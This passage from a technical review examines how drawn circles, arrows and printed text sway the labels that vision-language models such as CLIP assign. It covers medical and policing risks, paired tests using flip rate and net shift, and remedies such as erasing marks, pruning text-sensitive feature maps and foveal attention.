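These results are for generative models and don't show how an arrow affects the labels that a contrastive model such as PubMedCLIP assigns. Wang and colleagues also didn't remove calipers, so the results don't apply to measurements on ultrasound images.

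### When a mark should help

Whether an arrow on a medical image should influence a model depends on the task. If a radiologist has found a nodule and wants to know what kind it is, she can draw an arrow to show which one she means, and the model should follow it. But if the task is to find the nodule, the arrow gives away the answer. Wang and colleagues also distinguish assistance from a test of unaided search.

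Drawing a circle on a scan might help a medical contrastive model such as BiomedCLIP, which was trained on figures from biomedical articles and their captions. Those figures contain many arrows and circles that point to what the caption describes, so the model has had a better chance to learn this convention than a model trained on everyday photographs.

In ordinary photographs, circles helped CLIP find parts of birds but made it worse at naming the species. A line over the edge of a tumour could likewise hide detail needed for a diagnosis. None of the medical experiments described so far used a circle to help a contrastive model, so they don't show whether the benefit or the harm would be greater on a scan.

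A study of this question needs circles on healthy scans too, because otherwise a model could separate sick patients from healthy ones just by detecting the circles. If every scan has a circle, any improvement has to come from the circle's position.

The circle will also be in the wrong place some of the time. If a radiologist has to place it, the model can't save her the work of finding the abnormality, so a hospital would probably want a detector to do it. Let $g$ be the gain in accuracy from a correct circle, $l$ the loss from a misplaced one, and $q$ the share of scans on which the detector gets the position right. The average change is

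$$q\,g-(1-q)\,l$$

which is positive only if $q>l/(g+l)$. If a correct circle adds 6 points and a misplaced one costs 9, for example, the detector has to be right on more than 60% of scans before the circles help at all. A study that uses only the positions marked by experts measures $g$ and says nothing about $l$.

Misplaced circles may also cause more harmful errors. A circle around healthy lung tissue could make the model report a disease that isn't there, and a circle around the wrong part of a diseased lung could draw attention away from a real tumour. Researchers should count these errors separately because an average can hide missed cancers, as the red-tint experiment shows.

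### From stored images to patients

All of these experiments used stored images or exam questions, and none followed patients. They measured classification errors, which may or may not lead to wrong treatment. Winkler and colleagues' study is the closest to medical practice because it tested an approved product. If a doctor had trusted the network's false alarms, some patients might have had unnecessary surgery for harmless moles, but the study doesn't report that this happened. Kauffmann and colleagues built their COVID-19 classifier to demonstrate the problem, not for use in a hospital.

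A doctor who uses such a system sees the marks as well as the score, and may notice that a mark has distorted the score. She may also trust the score because it confirms the suspicion that led her to mark the image. Finding out which happens more often would require records of the exact image the system received, the score it gave and what the doctor then did. A hospital that stores only an unmarked copy of the image couldn't trace a wrong diagnosis back to a mark.

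## Testing for dependence on marks and reducing it

To check whether a model depends on a mark, a tester can score four versions of each image: one clean, one with the mark, one with a control mark, and one with the same mark in a different place. A control for a red circle could be a blue circle of the same size and thickness, or a red square. The underlying picture and the list of labels stay the same, so only the marks can explain a different result.

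### Flip rate and net shift

The flip rate is the share of images whose label changes when the tester adds the mark. The net shift measures how much one particular label gains. Out of $n$ images, suppose $n_{\text{in}}$ move to that label, $n_{\text{out}}$ move away from it, and $n_{\text{other}}$ switch between two other labels. Then

$$F=\frac{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}+n_{\text{other}}}{n},\qquad S=\frac{n_{\text{in}}-n_{\text{out}}}{n}$$

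In a hypothetical example, adding a red circle to 1,000 photographs changes 120 labels to "suspicious person" and 20 from "suspicious person" to something else, and no other labels change. The flip rate is 14%, but the net shift toward "suspicious person" is 10 percentage points because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

The 2023 figures for criminal labels are net shifts. With RN50x16, the convolutional network, the share of the 1,352 people from COCO who received a criminal label rose by only 3.9 points. That could mean that about 50 people moved to a criminal label and nobody moved away from one, or that 250 moved to one and 200 moved away. The second case would show a much stronger response to the circle.

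Using the same photographs with and without the mark also makes the net shift more precise. Its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}}-\frac{(n_{\text{in}}-n_{\text{out}})^2}{n}}$$

which is 1.1 points in the example. If the tester had compared 1,000 marked photographs with 1,000 different unmarked ones, and the label's share had been 40% and 30%, the standard error would have been 2.1 points. Matching the precision of the paired test would take about three and a half times as many photographs in each group.

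Sometimes a paired test isn't possible, because the suspected cue is part of the scene. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) instead compared photographs that contain a cue with others that don't. Llama-3.2, a generative model, recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. The hydrants in the two groups may also have differed in size or visibility. In street scenes with no hydrant, the model reported one seven times as often as in random images. A test of marks should likewise include images for which the label is false, since a circle could cause a model to label many of them "missing person" without changing its results on images where that label is true.

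### What the control marks can show

Suppose a red circle around a person raises the share of "suspicious person" by 10 points in three hypothetical models. The other two versions of the image help explain why.

| Net shift, in points | Red circle on the person | Blue circle on the person | Red circle in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +10 | +10 | +1 |
| Model B | +10 | +2 | +9 |
| Model C | +10 | +9 | +9 |

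Model A responds to a circle of either colour, but only when it surrounds the person. The circle may direct the model to the person, or the model may have learned that circled people are often suspects. Model B responds to red almost anywhere, and testing a red square would show whether the shape matters. In model C, any circle has about the same effect.

Existing tests use parts of this design, mostly with written words. Westerhoff and colleagues photographed objects next to sticky notes and painted over the word in one version, so the blank note served as the control mark. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) tests generative models by dividing each image into a grid of sixteen cells and moving a word from cell to cell. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) introduces 50,000 ImageNet photographs with the name of a wrong class printed at fixed positions.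 It counts an attack as successful only if the model chooses the printed class. This measures what an attacker can achieve well, but it leaves out images whose label changes to a class other than the printed one.

Generative models' answers can vary from run to run, so the tester should also ask about each clean image twice and count how often the answer changes without an edit. A contrastive model normally gives the same scores each time, so every flip comes from the edit.

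### Why accuracy can look fine

A mark can change many labels without changing accuracy. If 70 of the 140 flips in the first example correct an error and 70 create one, accuracy stays the same. Similarly, in *ActionLens*, swapping red and blue boxes barely affected accuracy but changed many individual answers.

Results also need to be split by source, because opposite shifts can cancel out. Suppose two hospitals each supply 500 scans. The first hospital's stamp changes the model's prediction to "disease" on 60 of its scans, and the second's changes the prediction away from "disease" on 60 of its scans. The combined net shift is zero, but the separate shifts are +12 and -12 percentage points.

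The COVID-19 classifier that Kauffmann and colleagues built looked accurate overall, but all of its false alarms came from the mixed-source collection. A tester can't split the results by source if nobody recorded where the images came from. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that BiLRP, their method for explaining similarities, revealed the reliance on text without that information.

### Erasing marks from the image

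The simplest remedy is to remove the mark before the model processes the image. This works well for written words. In tests by Hufe and colleagues, detecting and blurring the text recovered more accuracy than switching off the attention heads that process it.

Drawn marks are harder to find automatically. When Shtedritski and colleagues searched for them, only 70 of the 10,000 photographs that their detector ranked highest contained any. A program that edited all 10,000 would have altered about 142 clean photographs for every marked one. That ratio would be much lower in an archive where a third of the images have arrows, but a program that erases marks will still sometimes erase something else. A tester can measure the harm by running the program on clean images and counting how many of the model's predictions change.

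Erasing marks can also remove real evidence. The lettering on a police van helps to identify it, and a program that looks for red rings might erase the rim of a European speed-limit sign. If surgical ink crosses the edge of a mole, a program that removes the ink has to fill in the skin underneath, and the border it generates could be smoother than the real one. Using an unmarked original, if one exists, is much safer.

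For written marks, *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) describes a simpler method. OpenAI did not use mirrored images when it trained CLIP, so flipping a picture horizontally makes CLIP much worse at reading the text in it but mostly preserves the picture's meaning. The paper uses this to select training data, but a user could also compare the labels CLIP gives a photograph and its mirror image. If the labels differ, lettering is a likely cause. This test wouldn't work for a drawn circle, which looks the same in a mirror, and it would be risky for an X-ray, where left and right matter.

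### Rewriting the labels

Rewording the labels requires no access to the model's weights. It changes the text embeddings but not the mark's effect on the image embedding, so it helps only if the new wording makes the difference between the labels less sensitive to the mark.

Rewording seems able to reduce dependence on written words. In tests by Dreyer and colleagues, fuller wording helped with text in images but not with spurious visual correlations. The tests did not include circles and arrows, but these are visual cues without letters, so rewording may do little for them.

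A user could also add a label that describes the mark. This label might score highest for photographs where another label is correct, so the user would also need to check the label with the second-highest score.

Generative models allow longer instructions. Hosseini and colleagues tried several wordings of the question, asked the models to reason first, and told them about the misleading cue, but none of this reduced the bias much either. They also found spurious biases in the image encoder alone, and a better question can't fix those.

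### Removing features from the encoder

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired the encoder itself. Their CLIP model was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network in which each layer produces feature maps. Each map shows where in the image one pattern occurs. In an early layer, they removed the maps that responded most to text.

| Accuracy on eight kinds of truck | Original photographs | Logo on every photograph |
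|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| CLIP without the text maps | 85.2% | 85.0% |

On 400 test photographs, adding the logo reduced the number of correct answers by about 18 before the repair and by about one after it. The logo covered the same pixels both times, so the earlier drop can't have come from it hiding parts of the picture. The repair also didn't reduce accuracy on the original photographs, although the trucks include police vans and fire engines, which often carry useful lettering.

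They argue for fixing the encoder because otherwise everyone who trains a new classifier on it has to find and correct the same flaw. This is a good reason to repair a widely used model, but their evidence that the repair works comes from one logo, one architecture and eight classes. They don't report a repaired version of PubMedCLIP, so we don't know whether removing text maps would have reduced its false alarms for COVID-19.

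In vision transformers, switching off the attention heads that process written text has a similar effect. Liu and colleagues say that their training-free version also substantially improves the performance of several generative models when misleading text is present.

### Changing the training data

Another approach is to stop the model from learning the cue. *Less is More* (2023) starts from 1.1 billion image-text pairs, about 40% of which have text in the image. The researchers trained CLIP on three versions: the original, one without the images that contain text, and one with the text blurred. Each training run used about 11 billion samples, or about 10 passes through the full set and 16 through the filtered set of 0.7 billion. They report that removing text regions made training more efficient and the model more robust.

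Discarding 40% of the data is drastic, since much of that text does no harm. A more selective filter can look for text that repeats the caption. Lin and colleagues measure this overlap as

$$r=\frac{|\text{caption words}\cap\text{words in the image}|}{|\text{caption words}|}$$

For the caption "a bottle of Riesling" and a bottle with "Riesling" on its label, $r$ is 1/4. Computing $r$ requires a program that can read the text, and such programs miss a lot of the text in web images. *T-MARS* (2023) masks text instead, which only requires finding it. According to the paper, filtering by matching text takes ten times as much computation as masking.

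None of these filters would remove a photograph just because someone had circled a face in it. Nobody has yet retrained a model on images without drawn marks.

Developers can also fine-tune a model to rely less on a known cue by adding the mark to images at random. Suppose a collection of photographs contains 100 circled people, 60 of whom have captions about missing persons. The developers then draw circles on 10,000 more photographs of people, only 10 of which have such captions. The share of circled people with missing-person captions falls from 60% to 0.7% (70 of 10,100), so the circle becomes almost useless as evidence for that kind of caption. Dreyer and colleagues similarly corrected their melanoma classifier by adding random amounts of redness to the embeddings.

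### Guiding the model without drawing

Some users want the model to concentrate on one region, and don't need a visible circle for that. Zhuang and colleagues change the attention weights directly. Their method, which they call foveal attention after the part of the eye with the sharpest vision, requires no training. If $a_j$ is the class token's attention to patch $j$, the new weight is

$$a'_j=\frac{a_j\,e^{M_j}}{\sum_k a_k\,e^{M_k}}$$

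Here $M_j$ is zero outside the chosen region. Inside, it is highest in the centre and falls towards the edges. The best maximum was 0.2, which has a small effect because it multiplies a patch's attention weight by at most $e^{0.2}\approx1.22$ before normalisation. If 25 of 196 patches are in the region and all patches start with equal weight, the region's share of attention rises from 12.8% to at most 15.2%.

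The method changes only the class token's attention. When Zhuang and colleagues increased every patch's attention to the region, average accuracy at finding described objects fell from 45.2% to 39.3%. They think the change disrupted the information in the other patches. Drawing a red circle gives 41.3% accuracy on the same test.

For classification, they used the ViT-B/16 model and guided it to the main object in each image.

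| Accuracy | Unmarked | Red circle | Background blurred | Foveal attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 54.2% | 44.2% | 39.1% | 54.3% |
| Dog breeds | 56.5% | 52.4% | 51.9% | 58.3% |
| ImageNet-S | 64.9% | 62.8% | 53.8% | 67.3% |
| Waterbirds | 78.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% | 79.7% |

Zhuang and colleagues argue that drawn prompts spoil fine details, and these results partly support them. Foveal attention points to the same bird as the circle but doesn't lower accuracy, so pointing itself probably doesn't cause the harm. However, when they enlarged the circle by up to 200 pixels in each direction, accuracy on the bird species rose only from 44.2% to 47.8%, even though a circle that large should hide much less of the bird. The red line may therefore also shift the scores in another way, such as by adding information about itself to the embedding.

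The advantage over circles is less consistent for finding objects. When both methods used extra copies of each image and subtracted the scores of random sentences, the circle scored slightly higher on descriptions of people in RefCOCO, at 52.7% against 51.7%.

Other methods train the model to focus on a region. Zhuang and colleagues list Alpha-CLIP among those that fine-tune CLIP on image regions paired with texts. This fine-tuning needs suitable data and more computation. Foveal attention works with an existing model, but someone still has to supply the region's location.

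It also doesn't protect against a circle that is already in the picture. In principle, a user could set $M_j$ to a negative number on the patches under the circle's line. A value of -5 would cut their weight by a factor of about 150 before rescaling. But other patches may have picked up information about the circle in earlier layers. Zhuang and colleagues also tested only positive values.

### Which remedies have faced drawn shapes

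Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from written marks.

| Remedy | Tests on written marks | Tests on drawn shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing the mark | Yes | Arrows in medical exam questions, with generative models only |
| Fuller labels | Yes | No |
| Removing feature maps | One logo with lettering | No |
| Switching off reading heads | Yes | No |
| Filtering or blurring training images | Yes | No |
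| Foveal attention | No | As a replacement for helpful circles, not as a defence against misleading ones |

Using unmarked images is therefore the only remedy with published evidence for a hospital or police force that wants to keep circles from misleading a contrastive model. Either organization could start by running the paired test before and after each candidate remedy. A remedy that works should lower the flip rate on marked images without changing the labels of clean images.

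### What a model loses when it ignores marks

A model that ignores all marks can't use a helpful one, such as a radiologist's arrow to the nodule she is asking about. Text can be useful too, since it may be the only difference between two medicine boxes. Hufe and colleagues say that CLIP models without their reading heads aren't suitable for applications that benefit from recognising text.

Westerhoff and colleagues found that LLaVA models with larger language models understood written text better and were also harder to mislead with it, so better reading doesn't always make a model more vulnerable. A capable language model can apparently use the text when the question requires it and otherwise rely on the object. A plain contrastive model can't do this, because it computes the same image embedding whatever the user wants to know.

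In *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, Mao, Lin and Chu (2026) feed an instruction into the image network together with the patches, so the embedding depends on the question. They trained the network on about 16.4 million combinations of an ImageNet photograph with a question and answer written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. They argue against circles because a circle around a car can't show whether the user wants to know its colour, make or condition.

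SigLIP 2, a newer model than most of those in earlier work on written marks, was tested on images with a sticker in the middle showing the name of a wrong class. Instructions helped the model much more with reading the text than with ignoring it. The instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?" raised accuracy from 48.3% to 51.5%, while accuracy rose from 10.5% to 39.0% when the task was to read the word. However, the sticker also hid part of the object, which no instruction can restore. A test with a blank sticker would have shown how much of the loss in accuracy came from this.

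This flexibility also makes accuracy depend on the instruction. One version of the instructed model classified 49.3% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly without an instruction and 68.2% with "Classify the main object", the best wording that an automated search found. A poor instruction could reduce accuracy more than a misleading word in the image would.

For drawn circles, careful fine-tuning might avoid part of the trade-off. The random circles in the earlier example would teach a model to ignore circles because they have nothing to do with what the caption describes. Developers could instead draw each circle around the detail in the caption, using all kinds of captions, such as ones about a lost dog, a winning goalkeeper, or a crack in a wall. The circle would then still show where to look, but it would no longer appear mainly with words like "missing" or "suspect".
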